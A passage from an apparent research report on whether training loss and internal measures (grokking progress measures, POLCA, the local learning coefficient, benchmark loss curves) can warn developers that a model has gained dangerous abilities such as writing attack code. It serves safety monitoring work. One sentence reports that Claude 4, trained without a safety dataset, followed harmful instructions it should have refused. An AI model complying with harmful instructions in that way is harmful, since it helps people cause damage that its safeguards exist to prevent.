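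Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and testing on the rest. The finished network places each number at an angle on a circle, as on a clock with 113 hours. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past the top of the clock subtracts 113 automatically. For numbers a and b, the network scores each possible answer c by

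cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is highest when c is correct. The value of k sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. For a single k, some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one, so the network adds up the scores for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). All five waves peak together only at the right answer.

Once the researchers knew this, they could measure how much of the method an earlier checkpoint already contained. They defined two new losses:

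- Restricted loss keeps only the parts of the network's output that use the five values of k. It falls as the circle method starts to work.
- Excluded loss removes those parts and measures what remains on the training data. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

The table shows how these changed over the run. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
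|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The network built the circle method gradually over about 8,000 epochs, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The test loss fell only after weight decay, which shrinks the weights throughout training, had removed the memorised answers that were interfering with the method.

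Restricted loss would have given thousands of epochs of warning, but calculating it requires the values of k that the finished network uses. The total size of the weights can be calculated without those values, and it also fell smoothly before the test loss did, but its fall doesn't show what the network is learning or when it will succeed. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a change will happen, and that their measures apply only to small networks on this one task.

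It isn't clear how often large language models grok. Power and colleagues found that the delay before a model generalizes grows quickly as the training set shrinks. Near the smallest training sets that worked, removing another 1% of the data increased the typical time to generalize by 40 to 50%. With more data, the training and validation curves stayed closer together, and Nanda and colleagues report that with enough data the two losses fall sharply at the same time. A model that sees most of its text only once is closer to this case, so grokking is more of a concern when a model trains many times on a small dataset.

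In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the arithmetic-like tasks where it had first appeared, so the type of data does not by itself determine whether grokking occurs. They attribute the delay in generalization to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the size of the weights.

### Progress while the loss stays flat

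Grokking depends on memorisation, but a loss curve can also fail to show progress when there is nothing to memorise. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parity, the odd-or-even puzzle that Michaud and colleagues used for their 500 subtasks. In one version, three of 50 random bits decide the answer, and the network has to find which three. There are 19,600 possible sets, and a set with only two of the right bits predicts the answer no better than chance, so finding two of the three doesn't lower the loss.

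Each batch contained new random examples, so training and validation loss measured the same thing. In almost all the networks, performance stayed near chance for a long time and then improved rapidly. This happened in many kinds of network, including some with a single artificial neuron.

Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that the network searches at random until it finds the answer. If each step were a fresh guess, some runs would succeed almost immediately, but in a million trials none finished much faster than usual. Runs that began with the same weights took similar amounts of time even when they were trained on different data, so success didn't depend mainly on lucky examples. When the rule involved fewer bits, the networks found it faster, although nothing in their design specified that the rule was simple.

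Barak and colleagues' mathematical analysis shows that the average update favours the relevant bits very slightly from the start. Each step amplifies this difference, but the predictions don't improve noticeably until it is large. For an idealised network, they prove that the error rate is at least 49%, compared with 50% for guessing, for almost all of the time before the network succeeds.

A person watching the loss would have noticed the change only as the network solved the problem. They could have anticipated it by tracking the weights attached to each bit, if they knew to look for a rule involving only a few bits. The long plateau also depends on the network's design. In two of the wider designs, the error fell steadily from the start, without a plateau.

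### Abilities that prompts miss and abilities that fade

The experiments so far compare the loss with test performance, but a test can fail to bring out an ability the model already has. Park and colleagues showed this in 2024 with small image generators that drew simple shapes from descriptions of properties such as colour and size. They left some combinations of properties out of the training data and checked when the models could draw them. At some checkpoints, the models drew the wrong image from an ordinary description but the right one when the researchers exaggerated part of the description or directly changed the model's internal activity. Ordinary descriptions worked only later in training.

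The training loss couldn't have measured this ability, because the missing combinations were not in the training data. A capability evaluation with ordinary prompts would also have missed it at first. So if a drop in loss triggers an evaluation but the testers use only the obvious prompts, they may conclude that nothing has changed.

An ability can also disappear while the loss improves. In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained transformers to identify a picture after seeing a prompt of labeled pictures. The models could either use the examples in the prompt or remember the label from earlier in training. To see which method a model was using, the researchers tested it with labels that were valid only within the prompt. In many runs, the models first learned to use the examples, then lost that ability as they came to rely on memory, while their training loss kept falling.

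The final model had a lower loss than a middle checkpoint but could not do everything that checkpoint could. Evaluating only the final model would have missed what the middle checkpoint could do, which matters if the developer keeps earlier checkpoints and someone steals one.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

Many sudden gains can add up to a smooth average loss curve. To separate these gains, Kangaslahti and colleagues (ICLR 2026) track the loss on each example and split each change in that loss according to the direction in which the weights moved. They call the method POLCA.

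A model with 9 million parameters can be treated as a point in a space with 9 million dimensions, and training moves the point. Moving in different directions might improve different skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues analyse a run in four steps.

1. They go through the saved checkpoints in order. At each one, they find the direction in which the slope of the overall loss changes most quickly and add it to a list, ignoring directions that the list already covers.
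2. For each example and each direction, they estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement in that direction.
3. They add these changes up over time. This gives every example a separate loss curve for each direction.
4. For each direction, they group the examples whose curves have similar shapes and look for something that the examples in a group have in common.

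The estimate in the second step is

change in loss ≈ g × m + ½ × h × m²

where m is how far the weights moved in the direction, g is the slope of the example's loss in that direction and h is its curvature. Suppose that the slope is −2 in one direction and the weights move 0.2, so the loss falls by 0.4. In a second direction the slope is 1 and the weights move 0.1, so the loss rises by 0.1. Ignoring curvature, the example's loss falls by 0.3 in total, and the total gives no hint that two changes partly cancelled out.

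Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that was learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the digits of the answers by their plain loss curves, the groups matched the digits' positions (thousands, hundreds, tens or ones), because the network learned the positions at different times. But the plain curves did not isolate the digits that received a carry from the column to their right. Only 51% of the digits in the best group received a carry, about the same as in a random selection of tens and hundreds digits.

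One POLCA group was 97% carries and contained about 74% of the carries that the method had assigned to any group. More than a third of POLCA's groups, but none of the groups from plain loss, changed most sharply after step 1,000. The ordinary loss curve had already flattened by then, so a person watching it would have thought that nothing more was happening.

The choice of directions affected the results. With randomly chosen directions, the researchers still found a group with 90% carries, but only 3% of groups had a late change. When they attributed the loss to individual weights instead, only 2% of groups had a late change, and the best group had 79% carries.

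They then trained a three-layer model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and kept the 26 directions that reduced the loss over the run. In 22 of these, at least one group had a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on phrases that rename a noun moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases that do not, such as items in a list. Grouping by plain loss found only a simpler skill, completing nouns that the tokenizer had split into pieces, and showed sudden changes only very early in training.

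These results support the idea that a smooth loss curve can hide sudden learning, but the English experiment is harder to judge than the arithmetic one. For the arithmetic task, the researchers knew exactly which digits needed a carry. They had no such information for English, so they labelled groups by parts of speech and refined the labels by hand. This method finds grammatical patterns but would miss a skill such as following an argument. The skills they found are also far simpler than writing working attack code.

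POLCA cannot yet be used as an alarm. It needs frequent checkpoints and, at many of them, a calculation that takes a lot of compute, and Kangaslahti and colleagues have tried it only on small models. They also compare the first checkpoint with the last to decide which directions to discard, and they date sudden changes with the same formula as Chen and colleagues. As they ran it, the method could not have shown that a model had learned to carry digits until training had finished.

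### The local learning coefficient

A different approach measures the loss landscape around a checkpoint, meaning how the loss would change if the weights were slightly different. A network's weights can have many directions in which they could move without changing the loss. Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who founded the AI safety non-profit Timaeus, explain why they study the loss landscape in *Embryology of AI*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Their research builds on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses geometry to explain how models learn.

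Their main tool is the local learning coefficient, usually written λ. If a checkpoint sits at a low point of the loss, the nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher form a region around it. As ε becomes small, the volume of this region shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If the loss curves upward like a bowl in d directions, λ = d/2. With four such directions, λ is 2, so halving ε cuts the volume to a quarter. If two of the four directions are flat instead, λ is 1, and halving ε only halves the volume. A lower λ therefore means more ways to change the weights without harming the predictions, which is a sign of a simpler solution.

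Real networks have too many weights for researchers to calculate this volume directly. Researchers instead estimate λ by moving the weights randomly near the checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises on average.

The coefficient λ can change when the training loss does not. Hoogland describes two kinds of transition. In one, the model becomes more complex and its predictions improve, so λ rises as the loss falls. In the other, the model moves to a simpler solution that fits the data equally well, so λ falls while the training loss stays the same. He gives grokking as an example of the second kind.

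Hoogland and colleagues tracked λ in a small two-layer language model and in a transformer that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt. In both, they used changes in λ to divide training into stages. These stages coincided with changes in the models' behavior and internal structure, including the formation of induction heads in the language model. This is good evidence that λ responds to real changes in a network. But λ is a single number, like the loss, and the researchers needed other measurements to identify which ability had appeared when it rose.

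### Larger models and prediction in advance

Tests of these internal measures on larger models are at an early stage. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, says that Timaeus has applied its methods to models with 7 billion parameters and identified when important internal circuits appeared. These models are much larger than the toy models in most of these experiments, but still small compared with the largest commercial systems. Labenz's claim covers finding transitions but not forecasting them.

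Murfet does not expect large models to have hundreds of clear steps in their loss curves or in other measurements. He says researchers will need more sensitive ways to look for structure in training that appears uniform from the outside. If he is right, a method that detects obvious transitions in a two-layer network may need substantial changes to find much in a large one.

Labenz also says that Anthropic accidentally left a safety dataset out of Claude 4's training, and that the model then followed harmful instructions it should have refused. Timaeus hopes that measurements during training could one day reveal such problems before they seriously affect a model. Anthropic found this one by testing the model's behaviour, however, so the example counts in favour of ordinary testing.

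So far, researchers have mostly used internal measures to explain abilities after the fact. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how neural networks work internally, says that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues did this. Their measure shows that a warning existed, but not that anyone could have recognised it at the time.

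*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes work by Varma and colleagues, who explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one that weight decay favours. They predicted and then confirmed two effects: "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned to generalise goes back to memorising when trained further on too little data, and "semi-grokking", in which a network generalises late and only partially. These confirmed predictions are stronger evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards, but they concern how networks behave on a known task under new conditions, whereas a developer would need to predict that an unfamiliar ability is about to appear.

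In a fair test, researchers would choose a measure and a threshold before training, apply them to a run whose outcome they don't know, and count both missed abilities and false alarms. None of the experiments described here did this. In nearly all of them, the researchers already knew which ability would emerge and had a way to test for it.

In principle, the losses on individual examples could give an earlier warning than their average. If a new ability helps with many examples, their losses may begin to move together before the ability works well enough to lower the average. But someone still has to choose the examples, and for a rare ability that requires knowing beforehand what to look for.

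## Whether models with the same loss have the same abilities

Suppose a developer knows that its earlier models learned to write working attack code when their loss fell to a certain level. If models with the same loss have the same abilities, the developer can start testing each later model shortly before its loss reaches that level. Loss predicts many abilities well among models trained on the same text, but much less well when the text differs. Researchers have also produced models with almost the same loss but clearly different abilities.

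### Three model sizes on one curve

Du and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, using the same tokenizer and the same mixture of text, with four English tokens for every Chinese one. About 80% of the English text came from web crawls and 10% was code. The two smaller models trained on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint roughly every 43 billion tokens and tested it on 12 benchmarks, six in each language. The benchmarks covered trivia, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions and mathematical word problems.

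When each checkpoint's score was plotted against its training loss, the points from the three models fell on one curve on every benchmark. A small model needs more text than a large one to reach a given loss, but at the same loss, the smaller models scored about as well as the larger ones.

On eight of the benchmarks, the correlation between loss and score was between −0.96 and −0.99, where −1 would be a perfect straight line. Loss and scores would be correlated anyway, because both improve during almost any training run. The overlap between models of different sizes is stronger evidence that models with the same loss have the same abilities. A larger model could have been better at these tasks than a smaller one with the same loss, but apparently wasn't.

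Most of these checkpoints came from the middle of a run, where the learning-rate schedule keeps the loss higher than at the end of a shorter run. To check whether this distorted the result, Du and colleagues trained 28 more models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. Each model's learning-rate schedule finished when its training did. These models also fell largely on common curves.

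The same pattern appears in LLaMA, a family of models from Meta with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Du and colleagues read its losses and scores off published graphs for six benchmarks, and most of the points lay on one curve. But during the first tenth of its training, the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss. They suggest that smoothing in the published graphs could explain this, but they couldn't confirm it because they had no access to the checkpoints.

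### The threshold at a loss of 2.2

On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start of training. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese collection of exam questions), GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb.

All-or-nothing scoring can create a threshold like this, so Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures: the probability the model assigned to the correct option, and the Brier score. The threshold remained. The Brier score improved somewhat before the loss reached 2.2, but they didn't count this as progress because a model can improve its score just by spreading its probability more evenly. On four-option questions, a model that always puts all its probability on option A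 scores 1.5 (lower is better), while one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. Both models give the same probabilities whatever the question, so only a score below 0.75 is evidence that a model has learned something about the questions.

They make a similar objection to earlier work by Xia and colleagues, who found that models gradually gave more probability to correct options on another collection of tasks. The models also gave more probability to the wrong options, and the two probabilities diverged only near the end of training. A model can become more familiar with how answers are worded without getting better at choosing between them.

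It is unclear why such different benchmarks share a threshold. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, attribute sudden improvements on MMLU to models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. That doesn't explain the threshold on GSM8K, where the model has to write its own answer. Du and colleagues also point out that scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the beginning. They suspect that the four benchmarks are harder, but didn't test this.

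A threshold in loss would explain why some abilities seem to appear at a particular model size. The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues can only illustrate the point, because it describes models trained on different text. By that law, a model needs about 2.5 billion parameters to reach a loss of 2.2 when trained on 300 billion tokens, but only 1.1 billion when trained on 1.4 trillion. If an ability appeared at that loss, someone who compared only models trained on 300 billion tokens would conclude that it emerges at 2.5 billion parameters, although a smaller model could gain it by training on more tokens.

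#### Why 2.2 means nothing for another model

Another developer could not use 2.2 as an alarm level, because loss per token depends on the tokenizer and the text. Du and colleagues used a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens. If another tokenizer split the same text into 20% more tokens, a model that predicted the whole text equally well would have the same total loss, but its loss per token would be 2.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.83.

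The mixture of text can also change a model's average loss without changing how well it predicts each kind of text. Code is usually easier to predict than prose. Suppose a model has a loss of 1.0 on code and 2.33 on everything else. Its average loss is 2.2 if code makes up 10% of the training text, and 1.93 if code makes up 30%. Du and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest comparing models on a shared public test set, with a correction for vocabulary size.

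#### Why nobody knew the threshold beforehand

Du and colleagues describe the score on an emergent ability, with chance counted as 0, as

score = 0 if L ≥ η, and f(L) if L < η

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as the loss falls. Every model with a loss above η scores 0, so those models give no information about where η is. All 28 of the smaller models were close to chance on the four hard benchmarks. A researcher who had trained only those models could not have told whether the scores would start to rise at 2.2, at 1.9 or never.

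The 1.5-billion-parameter run used about one-eighteenth of the computing power of the 32-billion-parameter run, and its scores began to rise at about the same loss. A developer could therefore find some thresholds by training a small model for a long time, then watch for them when training a large one.

Using a small model to predict a larger one's abilities only works at losses that the small model can reach. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, a model with 1.5 billion parameters can't get its loss below about 2.00 however much text it trains on, while one with 32 billion can approach 1.80. If an ability appears at a loss of 1.9, the small model will never show it. Developers worry most about abilities that no model has had before, and these are likely to appear at losses that only the largest model reaches.

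### How training data changes what a loss means

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, tested which training choices change the relationship between a model's loss on general text and its loss on benchmark questions. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints, some from public models and the rest from Llama and Mamba models that the researchers trained themselves. Llama is a transformer, while Mamba has a very different design that reads text through a running summary, updated at each token.

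For a given set of training data, the losses followed a curve of the form

L_y ≈ K × (L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is a model's loss on one collection of text and L_y is its loss on another, such as the correct answers to a benchmark. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses models trained on this data could reach on each collection, and K and κ are constants the researchers fit to the checkpoints. Two models on the same curve with the same L_x also have the same L_y.

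Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed one choice at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve. Changing the training data moved the curve a lot, and even removing duplicates from one dataset moved it slightly. Model size, the amount of text a model reads at once, the learning rate and its schedule made almost no difference. Changing the tokenizer usually made a small difference once they measured loss in bits per byte.

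The table compares models with about 420 million parameters after about 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, C4 contains general web text, and The Pile (here without its copyrighted parts) contains text from many kinds of sources. The last two columns give the loss on correct answers.

| Training data | Model | Loss on similar text | Loss on MMLU answers | Average loss on five benchmarks |
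|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| The Pile | Llama | 2.75 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 2.75 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.17 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.17 | 5.04 | 4.75 |

The Llama model trained on The Pile had a lower loss on text like its training data than the model trained on FineWeb-Edu had on text like its own, but its loss on MMLU answers was twice as high. If a developer switched from The Pile to FineWeb-Edu, the training loss would go up even as the model got better at predicting MMLU answers. An alarm threshold chosen using The Pile would therefore be reached too late.

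Llama and Mamba were much closer to each other, but not identical. The two models trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same loss on similar text, yet they differed by 0.46 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions (5.73 for Llama and 5.27 for Mamba).

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found exceptions. Some public models did not fit the expected curve, possibly because they used the same weights to read tokens and to predict them. They cite Saunshi and colleagues, who found that gradually adding layers during training changed how well loss translated into accuracy. A low loss on correct answers also doesn't guarantee that a model chooses them. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the Mamba models never beat chance, although their loss on the answers kept falling along the curve.

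#### Repeated and paraphrased text

Developers are running short of good new text, so they increasingly train on the same text several times or on paraphrases of it written by another model. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) asked whether this changes a model's abilities at a given loss. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples from one text collection, Dolma 3. Some runs used each document once, others repeated the documents for up to 64 passes, and others added up to 16 paraphrases of each document.

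The three kinds of run reached very different losses from the same amount of original text. But when Qin and colleagues plotted average accuracy on five benchmarks against loss on held-out text, all the runs fell on a single curve. The same was true of average loss on the answers to harder benchmarks, where the models were too weak for accuracy to be informative. They conclude that loss on held-out text predicts ability regardless of how a developer stretches the data.

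That conclusion is probably too broad, since every document came from Dolma 3 or was a paraphrase of one that did. The result shows that repeating or rewording text makes little difference, but not whether switching to another source would. It is also an average over several benchmarks, so differences on single tasks could have cancelled out.

The result holds only for validation loss. Memorisation lowers the training loss on repeated documents, so a developer who watched only training loss would overestimate the model's abilities.

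### Why scores often don't follow a simple formula

Other researchers have found the link between loss and ability to be much less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. They checked how many of the tasks followed a formula that researchers commonly use for forecasts:

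y = a × e^(cx) + b

where y is the score on the task, x measures the loss on validation text, and a, b and c are constants. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) fitted the formula closely. On the rest, scores got worse as the loss fell, went up and then down, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern or showed no trend at all.

This finding is compatible with Du and colleagues' because the two groups tested different things. Du and colleagues asked whether two models with the same loss get the same score. Lourie and colleagues asked whether the score follows a smooth formula that a developer could extend to lower losses. In Du and colleagues' experiment, models with the same loss got the same MMLU score, but the scores didn't follow such a formula, because all three models stayed at chance until they reached the same loss and then improved. Nicholas Lourie evidently sees no conflict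 either. In the 2026 paper *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues rely on the "perplexity-capability correspondence" between loss and ability, while accepting that a model's abilities can be hard to know in advance.

For a warning system, the 39% figure mainly limits forecasting, because a developer can't assume that a dangerous ability will improve smoothly just because the loss does. But tasks with erratic scores are a problem for both claims, since two models with nearly the same loss can then score quite differently.

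Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large collection. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models were better than C4 models with the same loss at CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models looked better. A likely reason is that RedPajama contains more code, which lowers a model's loss on code without helping it much with conversation. This weakens the suggestion that developers could solve the comparison problem by measuring every model on one public test set. A shared test set puts the losses on the same scale, but which models look better still depends on the test set developers choose.

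Small differences in testing can matter as well. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean trend in a similar study by Magnusson and colleagues. Gadre and colleagues used fewer answer choices, among other differences. By contrast, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to follow no trend in Magnusson and colleagues' study, but only because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

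### When chance decides whether an ability appears

Du and colleagues trained one large model of each size, so they couldn't see how much results would vary between repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, repeating the run from hundreds of random starting points for a single design, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

At many model sizes, the results formed two clusters. Some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and others had not, with few in between. As the networks got larger, the share that succeeded grew gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at a particular size, so someone who trained one network at each size would probably have seen the ability appear suddenly at that size.

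To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any single digit of the correct answer. This loss changes continuously as a network improves, but the two clusters remained.

The smallest networks never learned to add numbers longer than those in their training data. Success abruptly became possible with three layers, or with two attention heads in each layer. One-layer networks perfectly added numbers of the lengths they had seen in training but failed on longer ones, so their lack of the more general ability could not be detected from their training results.

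Repeating the full training of a large language model is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, randomized the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on mixtures of news and MMLU-style questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the share of exam questions in the mixture decided the outcome:

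- At 5%, almost every run scored close to 0% on MMLU, because the models didn't produce valid answers.
- At 10%, the runs split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or more, which is the score for random guessing.
- Above 20%, every run scored around 25% or higher.

The split at 10% also appeared in the models' loss on the answers, and a statistical test gave less than a 0.1% probability of a split that clear if there were only one group. The 1.5-billion-parameter model didn't split at 10%, and all of its runs scored around 25% or more.

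The evidence that luck matters for serious abilities in large models is still weak. These runs differ mostly in whether a model answers in the right format, which is a shallow ability compared with designing a weapon. Scrambling two layers of a finished model also differs from training it again. The three large runs by Du and colleagues all began to score above chance at about the same loss, which suggests that luck doesn't shift every threshold by much.

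If it does matter, though, it limits what a developer can learn from earlier runs. Suppose three models reached a certain loss without gaining a dangerous ability. The probability that the next one gains it at the same loss could still be as high as 63%, because at that rate three models in a row would lack the ability about one time in 20. Few developers can afford to train three copies of their largest model, let alone enough to put a tight bound on this probability.

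### Experiments that keep the loss the same and change the ability

A more direct way to test whether loss determines ability is to deliberately build models with the same loss and look for differences between them. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) did this with artificial text in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. They generated sentences from a random grammar they had written, so they could calculate that the lowest possible loss was 3.196. They then trained models to fill in missing words until the models' losses were almost that low.

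To measure what a model had learned, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its internal activity to recover parts of each sentence's grammatical structure. If the model represents grammar clearly, a simple classifier can pick it out. They compared three cases:

| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training designed to spoil the internal representation | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
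| A table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The first two models had the same design and 235 million parameters each. Their losses differed by 0.002, but their accuracy differed by about 7 percentage points on both tasks. The third case is a hypothetical model whose only internal activity is the list of correct probabilities. It predicts perfectly but has the worst representation of grammar.

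Even without sabotage, larger models did better than smaller ones with almost equal losses, by up to 6.9% on the grammar data. Models also kept improving after their loss had stopped falling. Accuracy on a second kind of artificial text rose by 4.0% during this period.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the loss landscape. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the random variation between training batches slowly pushes the weights towards flatter regions with the same loss, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. Their flatter models had more useful representations. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model was more than twice as flat as the sabotaged one by their measure and scored 55.7%, compared with 50.2%.

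Du and colleagues give two reasons why this may not apply to large language models. Real models are far from the lowest possible loss, where Liu and colleagues found the clearest differences. Liu and colleagues also gave their models extra training before testing them, while Du and colleagues only prompted theirs. Both objections are reasonable, so we can't infer from these experiments how often ordinary language models with equal losses differ in ability. The experiments still show that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability.

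#### A higher loss and a better model

Recent work with real text has found a similar effect far from the lowest possible loss. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with up to 4 billion parameters using different strengths of weight decay, which is usually set to 0.1. They then fine-tuned the models on 12 tasks, including six that required step-by-step reasoning.

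The clearest case is a model with 1 billion parameters trained for a long time, on 140 tokens per parameter. Its loss was 2.6088 with the usual weight decay, 2.6208 with a weight decay of 0.3, and 2.7064 with 1.0. After fine-tuning, both models with the higher losses did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks, even though the largest difference in loss, about 0.098, is more than the 0.05 to 0.06 that the scaling law gives between Gopher and Chinchilla.

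Han and colleagues suggest that stronger weight decay gives a model a more orderly internal representation that later training can build on. In their tests, simple classifiers identified the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately when they used representations from models trained with stronger weight decay. Lower loss still usually went with better results, but they treat that correlation as only suggestive because they had at most ten models in each group.

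Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that weight decay made almost no difference, but they compared only values of 0.1 and 0.033 and tested models without fine-tuning them. Han and colleagues found the benefit at higher values and after fine-tuning, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The result after fine-tuning matters for safety because companies fine-tune nearly every model before release, and someone who steals the weights can fine-tune the model too. Two models that look equally weak straight after pre-training may therefore differ in how easily they can be made dangerous.

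#### Mixture-of-experts models

Models with the same loss can also differ in ability because of their architecture. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them on each token. Adding experts gives the model more room to store facts, which lowers the loss, but doesn't give it more computation for each token. Reasoning through several steps may depend more on computation than on stored facts. If so, a mixture-of-experts model would be worse at reasoning than a model with the same loss that uses all its parameters on every token.

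Tay and colleagues, whose work Du and colleagues cite, compared ordinary transformers with other designs, including Switch Transformers, an early kind of mixture-of-experts model. They found that models with the same pre-training loss could perform differently after fine-tuning. Du and colleagues did not test mixture-of-experts models themselves and list them among the designs that their conclusions may not cover. The Llama, GPT and Mamba models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared don't use experts either. This is a serious gap in the evidence because some of the largest models from DeepSeek and other developers are now mixture-of-experts models.

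If a developer found a loss threshold with an ordinary model and then switched to a mixture-of-experts model, the warning would come before the new model could reason well enough to be dangerous. Switching in the other direction would be worse, because the ordinary model could gain that ability before its loss fell to the threshold.

### What has to stay the same

Most of these results are consistent with each other after accounting for what each group of researchers kept fixed. Loss is a good guide to ability when models are trained on the same text, in the same proportions and with the same filtering. The models also need the same tokenizer (or a correction for it), a similar architecture and similar settings such as weight decay, and developers must test them in the same way. Under these conditions, a developer can change the model's size or the length of training and still expect roughly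 the same abilities at the same loss, although chance may decide whether a model near a threshold has a particular ability.

The checkpoints of a single run meet these conditions almost automatically if the developer doesn't change the mixture of text partway through. So do the small models that a developer trains on the same data to plan a large run. Models from successive generations usually don't meet them.

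The companies that train the largest models publish little about their data, so outsiders can't count how often they change it. The public record suggests that changes are routine. OLMo, a family of models with public training data, used the dataset OLMo-Mix-1124 for its second generation and Dolma 3 for its third. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it had more training text and better filtering. Results like this give developers a strong reason to keep changing their data, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues advise them to focus on data.

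After each change, a developer would have to find the thresholds again by training small models on the new data and testing them at many losses. Doing this is affordable for abilities that small models can gain. But if an ability appears only at a lower loss than any small model can reach, the developer has no earlier result to compare with and has to test the large model directly.

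## Measuring loss on text that bears on a dangerous ability

A developer worried about a particular ability can collect text that a model would predict well only if it had that ability, and measure the loss on that text alone. Detecting a rare ability then takes far less text, but the developer still has to choose the right text and work out what a given loss on it means.

### From loss to a test score

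The developer first gathers passages from one field, such as computer security, or test questions with correct answers written by experts. At each checkpoint, the developer computes the model's average loss on the passages, or on the correct answers when the model is given the questions. The last step is to compare these losses with scores on a capability test and fit a curve. A common choice is

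score = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(α(L − β)))

where L is the loss on the chosen text and γ is the score that guessing would give. At a loss of β, the model is halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and α sets how sharply the scores rise around that point. The table shows the curve for a test with four options per question, using invented values of α = 10 and β = 1.5.

| Loss on the chosen text | Expected score |
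|---|---|
| 3.0 | 25.0% |
| 2.0 | 25.5% |
| 1.8 | 28.6% |
| 1.5 | 62.5% |
| 1.2 | 96.4% |

Between the first two rows, the loss falls by one nat while the score rises by half a percentage point. On a test with 100 questions, a guessing model's score typically varies by about 4 points through luck, which would hide a rise that small. The loss still shows the progress because it depends on the probability of the right answer, even when that probability is too low for the model to choose it. Qin and colleagues therefore used loss on correct answers for the benchmarks that were too hard for their small models.

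However, the developer can't fit α and β while every checkpoint still scores at chance, so they don't know at what loss scores will start to rise. The thresholds that Du and colleagues found have the same limitation.

### When wrong answers become more likely too

A model can also give the right answer a higher probability than before, yet choose it less often. Suppose its probabilities for two options in a multiple-choice question change as follows, while the other options stay unlikely.

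| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the most tempting wrong option | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Loss on the right option (nats) | 2.30 | 1.90 |
| Option the model chooses | right | wrong |

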